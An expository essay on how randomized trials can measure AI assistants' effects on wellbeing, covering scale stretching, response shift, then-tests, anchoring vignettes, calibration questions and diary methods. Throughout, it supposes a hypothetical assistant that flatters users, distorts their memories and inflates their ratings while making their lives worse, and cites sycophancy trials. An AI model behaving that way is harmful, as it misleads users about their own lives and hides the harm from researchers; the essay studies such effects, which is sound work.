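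Economists often try to avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. That settles the ranking of the groups only if both curves are equally wide. If the widths differ, the groups' cumulative distributions cross, and stretching one end of the scale reverses the ranking. More data won't remove the problem, because the estimated widths almost always differ in large samples.

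Bond and Lang reversed well-known findings in nine areas of research this way, including one from a randomized trial. In that trial, an American housing experiment called Moving to Opportunity, some families in poor areas received vouchers that they could use only in neighbourhoods with little poverty. In a companion empirical paper, Bond and Lang (2018) report that 17.4% of those who moved with the voucher later described themselves as "not too happy", compared with 28.8% of similar people in the control group. The shares who were "very happy" were closer, at 26.2% and 24.2%. If happiness follows a bell curve, the movers were happier on average, but happiness varied more in the control group. If happiness instead has a long upper tail, though a less extreme one than American incomes have, the two groups were equally happy on average, and with any longer tail the control group was happier.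 Perhaps most families gained from moving, while a few who had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood lost a great deal.

To rescue these comparisons, Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) propose comparing medians in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* The person in the middle of a group stays in the middle however one stretches the scale, so stretching cannot reverse a ranking of medians. They point out that all nine findings still hold as statements about medians, because the median of a bell curve equals its mean. But a median is insensitive to harm at the bottom. An assistant that helped most users a little but seriously harmed a small minority could raise the median while lowering average wellbeing.

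Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask how uneven the steps would have to be. They had British and American respondents answer a life-satisfaction question and then arrange sliders to show how far apart the numbers from 0 to 10 had seemed to them. The 883 people who passed the checks averaged about 0.17 on an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. More than a third said they had meant the steps to be equal.

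Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,522 estimates. Some stretching of the scale could reverse the direction of about 60% of these estimates. This fell to about 25% when the stretching was no greater than respondents typically showed. Under the same limit, almost none of the papers' main estimates that had been statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed. The sizes of estimates were much less reliable than their directions. For example, the number of units of income that make up for unemployment varied a lot even under mild stretching.

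This is reassuring for a large trial with a clear result. A simple check also follows from the same mathematics. If the group with the assistant has a larger share of people at or above every number on the scale, no stretching of the scale can reverse the direction of the difference. The check does not cover differences between people who give the same answer, but Kaiser and Lepinteur found almost identical results when they measured life satisfaction on a continuous scale, so those differences probably matter little in practice.

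None of these replies deals with thresholds that an assistant has moved. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat the comparability of answers between people and over time as a separate concern and leave it aside. Using the median doesn't help, since the median answer will rise if most users lower their thresholds. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups used the same thresholds on questions with more than three possible answers, and every time they rejected the hypothesis that the thresholds were the same. In British data, for example, people seemed to need less happiness to choose the top life-satisfaction answers in years when they were disabled than in other years. But the test sets the two lowest thresholds to 0 and 1 in both groups and looks for differences in the others. If an assistant lowered all of its users' thresholds by the same amount, the change would show up in the results as greater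 happiness.

### What the comparison group receives

A trial measures an assistant's effect relative to whatever the control group did instead. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults, roughly representative of the population, for a single twenty-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in how cautious, specific and personalised their advice was. The control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests.

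Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but the advice seems to have done little for their wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, they scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing (by 0.09). At the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02, and the 95% interval for the change relative to the hobby group was −0.07 to 0.04.

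Luettgau and colleagues gave both groups a chatbot because earlier studies had found that people feel better after talking to one, but could not show whether discussing a problem helped or whether any friendly conversation would have done the same. Their design isolates the effect of discussing a problem, because any effect common to both kinds of conversation cancels out. For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether people are better off with GPT-4o than without it. If twenty minutes of talking to GPT-4o had raised everyone's wellbeing, or everyone's expectations of their friends, the difference between the groups would still have been close to zero. Even the advice was partly shared, since GPT-4o also gave the control group suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

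Wellbeing rose briefly after the conversations, then returned to about its starting level. Without a group that had no conversation, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the chatbot and how much from other causes, such as answering the same questions twice in an hour.

Other designs also cancel out influences that the groups share. The three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues drew its main conclusions from comparing assistants with one another, so they concern effects that a flattering assistant has and a neutral one doesn't. Both groups in Kraut and Yang's trial had already used ChatGPT for months, and two weeks without an assistant may be too short to undo whatever standards they had formed in that time.

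If two versions of an assistant shift their users' standards equally, the shifts cancel when the versions are compared. The difference in wellbeing scores then contains no reporting effect, and a developer can use it to choose between the versions. But the developer would need a reason to believe that the shifts are equal, and making one version warmer or more flattering could make them unequal.

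### Participants know whether they have an assistant

In a drug trial, half the patients can take a dummy pill without knowing it, but a conversation partner has no dummy equivalent. Researchers can hide which version of a chatbot someone is using, though not the fact that they are using one. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that their advice came from a language model.

People also come to a trial with opinions about what chatbots do. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness. Overall, 39% said hurt and 19% said help. Among adults under 30, 49% said hurt and 23% said help, while the most common answer among those aged 65 and over was "not sure" (40%). Respondents were judging the effect on users in general, not predicting the effect on themselves, but their answers suggest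 that many participants would start a loneliness trial expecting the assistant to do harm.

Such expectations can change answers in two ways. A student who believes that chatbots make people lonely may watch for signs of loneliness after receiving one and feel worse. That is a real loss of wellbeing, but the trial caused it as much as the assistant did. Or the student may feel no different but choose a lower number because it seems to be the right answer. That adds a third term to the sum, which could differ between students and pensioners even if the assistant affected both alike. The term could also be positive. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who said they had followed the chatbot's advice also reported larger gains in wellbeing, whether the advice concerned a personal problem or a hobby. The researchers suggest that some participants may have reported both because they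 thought they were expected to.

### When few people remain unexposed

Random assignment determines who uses the assistant, but an assistant can influence people who never use it. The woman's sister may not have one, but she still hears the woman's new views on how much a husband should listen. She may also come across the same views in a magazine article written with an assistant's help, or hear them from a school counsellor who consults one. If she is in the control group, some of the assistant's influence reaches that group too.

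Assistant B's users, as before, lose 0.1 points of wellbeing and rate any given life 0.4 points higher. Suppose that people around them also lose 0.1, because their friends are less often free in the evening, and pick up enough of the new outlook to rate any given life 0.3 higher. Users' answers then rise by 0.3 and everyone else's by 0.2. The trial's measured difference is 0.1, all of it a reporting effect, and the loss of wellbeing cancels out because both groups share it.

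Researchers can limit the assistant's indirect influence on the control group by assigning whole schools or towns, so that most of a participant's friends are in the same group. This doesn't prevent influence through national media, and it works only while some towns don't have the assistant. Researchers could also recruit people who have avoided AI altogether, but those people would be self-selected. According to Pew, younger Americans are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, so people who avoid chatbots would differ from users in age and probably in much else. Recruiting people without prior exposure is already difficult. The sample of Luettgau and colleagues included experienced chatbot users, who were more likely than others to follow the advice, and for them the study added twenty minutes to their existing chatbot use.

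### A baseline from before first use

A survey taken before people first use the assistant lets researchers check that the groups started out alike and see whether the people who later drop out were unhappier to begin with. It also makes the trial more precise. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first removes 36% of the variance in the second, which makes 1,000 people per group about as informative as 1,560 would otherwise be. Researchers cannot collect these early answers later, because a person whose standard has changed may no longer be able to answer by the old one.

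Any comparison of two groups or two dates assumes that respondents keep the same internal standard throughout, a point made by Howard and others and summarized in *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* (Rees, Clarke and colleagues, 2005). If the programme under study changes that standard, subtracting the baseline rating does not remove the change.

A control group with its own baseline corrects for changes of standard that would have happened anyway, such as those that come from being a few months older. It doesn't correct for a change that only the treated group undergoes. Such changes seem to occur. Rees and colleagues cite a study in which stroke survivors later rated their earlier quality of life lower than they had at the time, while a control group did not. In the example of the two assistants, every group might start at 7.0, and the users of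 both A and B would finish at 7.3. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.3 for each.

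## Testing whether the respondent's scale has moved

Assistants A and B both raise their users' answers from 7.0 to 7.3, but A improves its users' lives, while B makes its users rate their lives more generously even though their lives have become slightly worse. Health researchers and economists look for this difference in several ways. Usually they ask people to rate something that has stayed the same, such as their own past, an invented person or the darkness of a circle. If that rating changes, the scale may have moved. They can also check for changes in how the answers to a long questionnaire relate to each other. Every method assumes that some part of the respondent's judgement has not changed, and an assistant that people talk to every evening could change that part too.

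### Rating the past again

The then-test comes from the 1979 study of dogmatism by Howard and others. Respondents rate themselves before a programme and again after it, then immediately rate how they were before it began. Vanier and colleagues explain that people presumably give the last two ratings in the same frame of mind, so a change of standard should not affect the difference between them.

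Suppose a man rates his life at 6 before he gets an assistant and at 6 again six months later. The interviewer then asks him to rate his earlier life by his current standards, and he says 4. By the then-test, his life has improved by 2 points (6 − 4), and recalibration has lowered his answers by 2 points (4 − 6). An ordinary survey would show no change because the two effects cancel out.

If people remember accurately, the then-test can also tell A from B. A's users would rate their earlier lives at 7.0, as they did at the time, which gives a gain of 0.3. B's users now rate any given life 0.4 points higher, so they would rate their earlier lives at 7.4, which correctly gives a loss of 0.1.

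The then-test relies on people's memories of their own happiness, which are poor. Medical Xpress (2022) describes research by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik in which only about half of the respondents in one survey correctly recalled how their life satisfaction compared with a year earlier. In French and American data, people on average remembered being less happy than they had said at the time. Prati reports in a working paper that happy people remembered their lives as having gone better than they had, while unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had worsened. An assistant that put its users in a good mood on the day of the second survey could therefore lead them to rate their past too low, and the then-test would show an improvement that never happened.

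People also fill gaps in memory with beliefs about change. In the process Vanier and colleagues describe, a person first assesses their current state, then uses a theory of how much they have changed to infer their earlier one. Someone who expected a course to improve a skill but learned nothing may decide that they were worse before it. An assistant could easily supply such a theory by telling a user every few weeks how much they have improved.

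The woman with the evening conversations lowered her answer from 7 to 6 only because she now expects more of her marriage. If she remembered last year accurately and judged it by her new standard, she would rate it 6, and the then-test would correctly show no change. But suppose the conversations have also wrongly persuaded her that her husband's silences last year were contemptuous, and she now rates that year 5. The then-test would show a one-point improvement from using the assistant, even though the assistant had only distorted her memory.

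A control group can correct for the effect of ordinary forgetting. In the following example, everyone understates their past wellbeing by 0.2 points, and the last row adds a version of B that makes its users remember their past as another 0.4 points worse.

| Group | Before | After | Earlier life, rated again | Change by the then-test | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | +0.2 | – |
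| Assistant A | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Assistant B | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Assistant B with gloomier memories | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Subtracting the control group's result gives the right answer for A and for the ordinary version of B. It fails for the last version of B, which looks exactly like A, because the control group's memories have not changed in the same way.

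Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list two further weaknesses of the test. Respondents may want to justify the effort they have put in, or to give the answer that seems expected of them. The test also uses group averages, so it works only if most people's standards move in the same direction. If an assistant made half its users stricter and the other half more lenient by the same amount, the average recalibration would be zero.

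### Rescaling the happiness of whole countries

Economists have applied much the same method to national statistics. In many countries, average reported life satisfaction has stayed flat through decades of economic growth, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) ask whether this is because people's scales have moved. As living conditions improve, people's idea of the best possible life improves too, so they may need to be more satisfied to give the same number.

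Prati and Senik model this as a scale that can shift or stretch. If the scale shifts upwards by 2 points, someone who would once have answered 8 now answers 6, though they are just as satisfied. If the bottom stays fixed and the range grows by a tenth, the same person answers about 7.3. To estimate the change, Prati and Senik compare what people said in one survey with how people in a later survey rated that earlier time. Suppose a country averages 7.0 in both years, but in the second year people rate the first at 6.5. On the first year's scale, satisfaction has risen to 7.5 if the scale shifted (7.0 + 0.5), or to about 7.54 if it stretched (7.0 × 7.0 ÷ 6.5).

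Applied to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, this correction turns the flat line into a substantial rise that roughly tracks income per person and human development. Ukrainians reported about the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected index shows a large loss after the Russian invasion. Reported satisfaction also held up in many countries during the first year of COVID-19, while the corrected index fell. In both crises, people seem to have lowered their standards as life got worse, which kept their answers steady.

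Prati and Senik are careful about what the correction assumes. Easterlin's own explanation was the hedonic treadmill, according to which rising aspirations make people feel less satisfied than their circumstances would once have made them. Rescaling means that people do feel more satisfied but grade their lives more harshly. If *c* stands for circumstances, *a* for aspirations, *h* for felt satisfaction and *f* for the step from feeling to number, the two accounts are:

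*hedonic treadmill: answer = f(h(c, a))*

*rescaling: answer = f(h(c), a)*

Both can produce the same answers, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively distinguished between them. They show what the history of happiness would look like if rescaling were the explanation, but they don't claim it is the only one.

The same doubt applies to then-tests of AI assistants. The woman's higher expectations may have made her marriage feel worse, or she may feel the same and be rating it more strictly. Easterlin thought that people asked about their past satisfaction recall their past circumstances and judge them by today's aspirations. If she does this, she will rate last year at 6 in either case, and the then-test will show no change even if she has become less happy.

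Memory is the other problem. Prati and Senik allow for memory errors, but assume the average error is the same however far back people look. They defend this with research on memory and an experiment in which British respondents recalled their income brackets, a scale nobody can reinterpret. But someone who discusses their life with an assistant every week has many more occasions to revise their view of their past happiness than of their past salary. The corrected index also adds up the yearly differences. If assistants led a population to remember each previous year as 0.1 points worse than it was, and the memory correction missed this, the index would rise by a spurious point in ten years.

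### Rating an invented person

Anchoring vignettes don't depend on memory. Gary King and others proposed them in 2004 for comparing survey answers between people. Researchers write a short description of an invented person, and respondents rate that person's life on the same scale as their own. The description might read: "Anna has a secure job and two close friends. Her husband often works late, and they have a proper conversation about once a week."

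To test whether the scale has moved, researchers ask people to rate both their own lives and Anna's before and after using the assistant. Suppose a user's rating of his own life rises from 6 to 7, and his rating of Anna's life rises from 5 to 6. Nothing has happened to Anna, so he has probably become more generous in his ratings. He still places himself one point above her, which suggests that his own life has not improved either. In a randomized trial, the researchers can also compare the two groups' ratings of Anna directly.

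The correction assumes response consistency, meaning that people use the scale the same way for the invented person as for themselves. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that respondents understand the description the same way across the groups and from one survey to the next.

An assistant breaks response consistency if it changes how people judge their own lives but not how they judge strangers' lives. The woman has talked for months about her own husband and never about a husband like Anna's. She may expect a great deal of him while still thinking that one proper conversation a week is normal for other couples. She then lowers her own rating from 7 to 6 but still gives Anna a 5, so the vignette correction treats the entire one-point drop as a loss of wellbeing.

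The reverse can also happen. Suppose the assistant has taught a user to see working late as a sign of emotional neglect. His own wife is home by five, so he still rates his own life at 7, but his rating for Anna drops from 5 to 4 because he now imagines a sadder marriage behind the same words. This breaks vignette equivalence. A researcher applying the correction would infer that his standards had become stricter by a point and that his own life had therefore improved by a point.

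*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar objections from the economist Angus Deaton and others. Respondents may differ in how much they sympathize with the invented person, or they may fill in missing details from their own situation. More detailed vignettes leave them less to fill in, but life satisfaction covers so much that no short description can include everything relevant.

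Correcting with vignettes also makes the estimate less precise. If people's ratings of Anna vary as much as their ratings of their own lives and the two are uncorrelated, subtracting one from the other widens the confidence interval from 0.12–0.48 to 0.05–0.55 in the earlier example of 1,000 people per group. Averaging several vignettes would reduce this loss of precision.

### Calibrating with circles

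Benjamin and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking people to rate things that have nothing to do with their lives. Their calibration questions have the same correct answer for everyone. In one set, respondents rate how dark three circles of different shades are, using the same slider from 0 to 100 that they use to rate their happiness and life satisfaction. If one person regularly gives higher numbers than another for identical circles, that person probably gives higher numbers in general.

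The researchers describe each person's scale use with two quantities. The shifter is how high the person's answers tend to be, and the stretcher is how widely they spread. For example, a user might rate a pale circle at 20 and a dark one at 80 before getting an assistant, then at 30 and 90 six months later. Her shifter has gone up by 10. If her life satisfaction rating rises from 60 to 70 over the same period, the correction removes the whole increase. In practice, Benjamin and colleagues apply the correction to groups, because estimates for individuals are biased and noisy when based on only a few questions.

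They tried the method on about 3,350 online workers, using 18 calibration questions that included visual questions and vignettes. To check that it worked, they asked people for their height both in feet and inches and on the 0-to-100 slider. The two answers should agree closely once differences in scale use are removed. A one-standard-deviation difference in measured height went with a difference of 0.49 on the slider before the correction and 0.85 after it. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

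General habits of scale use accounted for roughly three fifths of the differences in how people used the scale, on average across 60 topics. The rest was specific to the topic, so someone might rate circles much as other people do but rate marriages unusually harshly. An assistant seems much more likely to change how someone uses the scale for a particular topic. Talking about her husband for eight months gives the woman no reason to rate a grey circle as darker. If she moves her life-satisfaction slider from 70 to 60 because she expects more of him, her circle ratings stay the same, and the correction removes none of the 10-point fall. The three-fifths figure describes existing differences between people, not changes caused by conversation, so it does not mean that calibration questions would catch three fifths of an assistant's reporting effect.

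Researchers could use calibration questions about life satisfaction itself, but these would have to be vignettes, with all the problems of the vignette about Anna's marriage. Benjamin and colleagues present this as an unavoidable trade-off. Questions close to the subject could capture more of the relevant scale use, but people are more likely to interpret them in different ways. Using more distant questions gives clearer answers but misses any scale use specific to the subject.

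Calibration questions would still be worth including in a trial, because they could detect a general change in scale use, such as users picking up the habit of giving extreme ratings from an enthusiastic assistant. Both groups would need to answer them, since scale use drifts even without an assistant. When Benjamin and colleagues resurveyed 2,472 people, typically seven weeks later, only about 55% of the variation in the shifter had persisted, compared with nearly 90% for the stretcher.

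The stretcher, or how widely a person spreads their answers across the scale, matters in a randomized trial even when the assistant doesn't change it. If an assistant improves two people's lives equally, but one spreads their answers twice as widely as the other, that person's answer may rise by 10 points and the other's by 5. If the assistant helps people with widely spread answers more than it helps others, the measured average gain will be too large. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an evaluation of the paper by two specialists, strongly praises the method but notes that the paper is an interim version.

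### Looking for a change in the pattern of answers

A measurement invariance test needs no extra questions, but it does need a questionnaire with several items. It cannot work on a single question about life satisfaction. The version that response-shift researchers use most comes from the psychologist Frans Oort, who set it out in 2005. It treats each answer as a product of the respondent's underlying wellbeing, which nobody observes directly:

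*answer to an item = intercept + loading × underlying wellbeing + remainder*

The intercept is the answer people tend to give at a fixed level of wellbeing. The loading is how strongly the answer follows wellbeing. If an item has a loading of 0.5, a person whose wellbeing is one point higher will tend to answer half a point higher. Researchers estimate the intercept and loading before and after a treatment, then test whether either has changed.

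A changed loading suggests reprioritization. If the loading for satisfaction with relationships rises from 0.5 to 1, relationships have become more closely tied to how people feel about life as a whole. A loading that moves to or from zero suggests reconceptualization. For example, patients might come to see poor sleep as part of their depression, and their answers about sleep would then begin to follow their answers about mood. A changed intercept suggests recalibration, because people at the same level of wellbeing now give a higher or lower answer to the item.

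Suppose a questionnaire asks about relationships, work, health and free time, and all four items have a loading of 1. After respondents have used an assistant for six months, the average scores for work, health and free time have each risen by 0.3, while the average for relationships has fallen by 0.5. The simplest explanation is that wellbeing has risen by 0.3 and the intercept for relationships has dropped by 0.8. Researchers would probably conclude that people had become stricter in rating their relationships, and adjust for it.

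But people's relationships may really have become worse. Sébille and colleagues give the example of patients who rate their acute pain lower but their general pain about the same. These patients may have got used to acute pain, or they may have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain. The statistics look the same in both cases. If Assistant B's users spend fewer evenings with friends, their friendship ratings should fall more than their other ratings, and an automatic adjustment would remove the harm the survey was meant to find.

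Now suppose that the assistant makes people more generous about everything, and all four averages rise by 0.4 with no change in wellbeing. The test finds nothing wrong, for the same reason that lowered thresholds on a single question look like greater wellbeing. For an item with intercept *i* and loading *l*, and a person with wellbeing *w*, adding an amount *s* to wellbeing gives

*i + l(w + s) = (i + ls) + lw*

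The left side describes someone whose wellbeing has risen by *s*. The right side describes someone whose wellbeing is unchanged but for whom the intercept has risen by *ls*. If every item's intercept shifts in this way, both descriptions fit the data equally well.

Invariance tests assume that only a minority of items have shifted. An assistant that led users to rate their relationships, work and free time more generously, but not their health, would break this assumption. It would then be easiest to interpret the data as showing that wellbeing had risen and that users had become stricter about their health, although health is the only item they still judge as before. An assistant that is consistently cheerful about its users' lives might well have this effect.

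Psychiatric treatment is a closer precedent than most of the medical studies, since much of it is conversation. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to 206 Dutch outpatients, most of them with depression or anxiety. The patients received medication, psychotherapy or both, and filled in a 37-item symptom questionnaire twice, an average of 19 weeks apart. Their total symptom score fell from 66.7 to 57.3 out of a possible 148.

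Carlier and colleagues found signs of reconceptualization in the items on mood, and of reprioritization in those on physical and cognitive problems. Patients' answers were also more consistent with one another after treatment, as if they had formed a clearer idea of which symptoms belonged together. The study found no recalibration, but the test could have missed a recalibration of all the items together. The study also had no untreated group, and its statistical model fitted the answers poorly even before treatment. Sébille and colleagues warn that a badly specified model can indicate response shifts that never occurred or hide ones that did.

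### How often the tests find a shift, and whether they agree

A review by Sawatzky and colleagues suggests that the choice of method can influence whether a test finds a shift. They counted 82 studies that used the then-test and 44 that used structural equation models, the family of methods to which Oort's test belongs. A shift appeared in 39.2% of the individual recalibration tests that used the then-test, but in only 16.4% of those that used structural equation models. The two methods were mostly used with different patients and questionnaires, so the gap does not show how often they would disagree about the same people.

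The typical size of recalibration was 0.22 standard deviations for both methods, but that agreement is misleading. For the then-test, Sawatzky and colleagues could calculate sizes for many results that the original researchers had not counted as shifts. For the structural equation models, over 95% of the available sizes came from shifts that researchers had detected, so the typical shift across everything the models tested was probably smaller.

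The review also converted all shifts to positive numbers, ignoring their direction, so random error looks like a shift. A then-test with 50 people would typically show a shift of about 0.1 even with no real recalibration. Small studies did report larger shifts, with a median of 0.26 in those with fewer than 57 people and 0.15 in those with 255 to 410, although the median was 0.20 in the few results from larger samples. The sizes also varied widely around these medians, so subtracting 0.22 from an assistant's results as a standard correction would be a mistake.

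Of the 20 studies that involved psychological treatment, 18 found at least one shift. Shifts appeared in 10.9% of these studies' individual tests, and the median size of recalibration was 0.23. Researchers who study conversation-based assistants therefore have good reason to test for a shift rather than assume one.

Interviewers can ask people directly whether a "good day" means the same to them as it did a year ago. *Response shifting* brings together 14 interview studies, and the researchers in all of them concluded that a shift had occurred. In one, 15 stem-cell transplant patients (54% of those interviewed) described a change in what they counted as good quality of life. In another, researchers found signs of a shift in 13 of 46 interviews with stroke patients. But the researchers in ten of the studies acknowledged other possible explanations, including faulty memory. Many of the stroke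 patients said very little, or described the same problem in different words on different occasions. Interviews also miss changes of standard that people have not noticed.

Methods disagree partly because researchers still dispute what response shift is. Howard and his colleagues defined it as the difference between a respondent's original rating of a period and their later rating of it. On that definition, a respondent who has simply forgotten the past has undergone a response shift. In 2004, Bruce Rapkin and Carolyn Schwartz defined it as a change in how people think through a question, when that change explains a result that their health and circumstances do not. Oort's approach looks for a gap between answers and wellbeing, and Vanier and colleagues define response shift in terms of such a gap. Sébille and colleagues consider the gap necessary but not sufficient, since it may have another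 cause.

Researchers disagree even about what a simple vignette measures. If a respondent rates the same invented patient higher than before, Sébille and colleagues classify the change as reprioritization, because the respondent seems to value that state of health differently. Benjamin and colleagues discuss vignettes as a way to measure how people use the numbers on a scale. Anyone who reads that a trial "found no response shift" therefore needs to know which test the researchers used and what kind of change it could have detected.

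### Use in trials of AI assistants

The main wellbeing conclusions in the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Kraut and Yang rest on ordinary questionnaire scores, not on a then-test, anchoring vignettes, calibration questions or a test of measurement invariance. Other AI trials may have used one of these methods, but the best-known results on assistants still combine any real effect on wellbeing with any effect on how people report it.

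Adding these tests to a trial would not be expensive. Both groups could rate three or four invented people at the start and at the end, in situations like those that users discuss with the assistant. The trial could also add a then-test at the end and a few circles to both surveys. If the two groups rated the same invented people differently, that would be direct evidence that the assistant had changed how its users judged lives, though it would not show exactly how much of that change carried over to their own.

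Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, partly because the effects are likely to be small. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group. If the assistants had shifted ratings of an invented person as much as they shifted social satisfaction, a simple comparison of two groups of that size would have had about a 74% chance of detecting the shift. If the shift had been half as large, the chance would have been about 25%.

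## Measures that rely less on the respondent's judgement

The woman's 6 is hard to interpret because it depends on her idea of a good marriage, which her assistant has changed. Then-tests and vignettes try to correct an answer like hers afterwards. Researchers can also use measures that rely less on her judgement. They can ask how she feels at this moment or how long she slept, ask her sister how she is doing, or look up how often she has called in sick. Her changed standards can affect a measure less if it is further from her overall judgement of her life, but such a measure may also be less related to how well her life is going.

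### Feelings during the day

Prompts during the day and activity diaries both ask about feelings instead of life as a whole. In a diary method called day reconstruction, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as a commute or a meal, and rate how each one felt. Researchers then average the ratings, giving longer episodes more weight:

*average feeling = sum of (hours × rating) ÷ total hours*

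Neither method asks the woman what she expects of a husband. She also doesn't have to decide how much her marriage counts, because her experiences are weighted by how long they last. If an assistant convinced her that love matters more than money, her average would stay the same unless she also spent her hours differently or enjoyed them more.

Diaries would help with Assistant B, which raises life-satisfaction answers by 0.3 points while making its users' lives slightly worse. Suppose each user spends an hour a day with the assistant instead of with friends. On the diary scale from −3 to +3, they rate that hour +1, but would have rated the hour with friends +2. Over sixteen waking hours, their average falls by about 0.06. B has also persuaded its users that other people's lives are duller than theirs, but that gives them little reason to rate a bus ride more highly. The diaries would therefore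 show the small loss, but only in a large trial. If daily averages had a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

If wellbeing consists of feeling good, such averages come close to measuring it directly, but they are a poorer guide to whether someone is satisfied with their life. Scores from day reconstruction are also less stable over a month than overall ratings, perhaps because the same weekday can differ from one week to the next.

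A trial with students shows how much can depend on this choice. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted an unfamiliar first-year student, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot instructed to be a supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before and after the two weeks. The scale includes questions about feeling left out and lacking companionship.

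According to The Indian Express, loneliness fell by 9% among students who texted each other, but by only 2% among those who used a chatbot called Sam and among those who journaled. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling, so a company that measured only mood could have advertised Sam as a success.

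The loneliness scale is a self-report too. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which could have raised students' standards for good company and so hidden an improvement. The trial did not test for this, but students' behaviour afterwards was consistent with the loneliness scores. Petrova (2026) writes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the human group exchanged contact details, while very few in the chatbot group kept chatting. She adds that the human pairs had briefly met in the laboratory, which may have given them an advantage. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, so people with little company might respond differently.

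### Whether people know what they feel

A person reporting even a present feeling has to give it a name or a number, and an assistant can suggest one. Psychologists have studied this kind of suggestion since 1966, when Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of semi-nude women while playing them a fake heartbeat that they believed was their own. The students found a picture more attractive if the sound had changed while they were looking at it.

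In a similar experiment, reported in *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions*, Valins (2005) told some participants afterwards that the heartbeats had been false. They accepted this, but their attitudes to the pictures remained the same as those of participants who had not been told. If an assistant's remarks about a user's feelings worked in the same way, a warning at the top of a questionnaire would not undo their effect.

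Researchers have disagreed about what the false heartbeat changed. A replication, *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972), concluded that the false heartbeat may have drawn participants' attention to certain pictures and so caused real bodily reactions to them. If so, the participants' feelings had changed, and their higher ratings were accurate. In *False physiological feedback and emotion*, Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) attributed much of the effect to participants doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. In the last of their four experiments, only participants who said they were supposed to rate the pictures with feedback higher did so. Those participants may have felt no differently about the pictures.

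A recent experiment found a weaker effect. Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, had 40 people rate the emotion in photographs of faces while a device on one hand pulsed 20% faster or slower than their heart. On average, the pulses made no difference to the ratings. Within each 20-second block, however, an effect built up from one face to the next. People came to see frightened and angry faces as more intensely negative with the faster pulse and less so with the slower one. The researchers looked for this effect after finding no difference in the averages, so it is weaker evidence than such a difference would have been. The participants also rated other people's emotions rather than their own.

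The experiment most similar to using an AI assistant involved software that interpreted people's feelings for them. Hollis and others, in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), recorded the skin conductance of 64 people, a measure of how much they sweat. One system presented the readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged", another presented them as a sign of being "stressed", and a third offered no interpretation. The interpretation significantly influenced what people thought they were feeling. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. An assistant usually has no sensor on the user's skin, but after eight months of evening conversations, the woman might well believe that hers understands her feelings better than she does.

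*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of real and false bodily feedback, with 1,364 participants in total. Most of the studies found a significant effect on emotion. But the reviewers rated only four studies as good, nineteen as fair and two as poor, and most participants were students reacting to something like a picture or a speech task. These experiments make it plausible that an assistant could change how people report their feelings, but they don't show how large that change would be over several months.

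Researchers can reduce the problem by asking questions that require less interpretation. The man who learned from an assistant to call his tiredness "anxiety" would report more anxiety on a survey. If the survey asked only how pleasant or unpleasant he felt, he would have less reason to change his answer, unless the new label had also made him feel worse.

### Factual questions

The question "How many people did you talk to yesterday?" has a correct answthat does not depend on how much company a person thinks they ought to have. So do questions about hours slept, meals eaten with others and days off work. If the assistant had only raised the woman's expectations of her husband, she would rate her life satisfaction at 6 but spend as many evenings with him as before. This would suggest that her standards had changed rather than her marriage.

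People still have to remember the facts, and an assistant can affect which ones come to mind. If the woman now thinks that her husband's silences are contemptuous, she may remember more silent dinners last month than there were. She is less likely to be wrong about last night's dinner, so questions about yesterday are more reliable. Questions about time spent with others should also specify human beings, since some users may count the assistant as company.

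The larger weakness of counts is that they don't measure quality. In the trial by Li and colleagues, students in both the chatbot and human groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, but only those who texted a person became less lonely. Counting hours was no more informative in the three-week sycophancy trial, where the groups spent almost the same amount of time with others but differed in social satisfaction.

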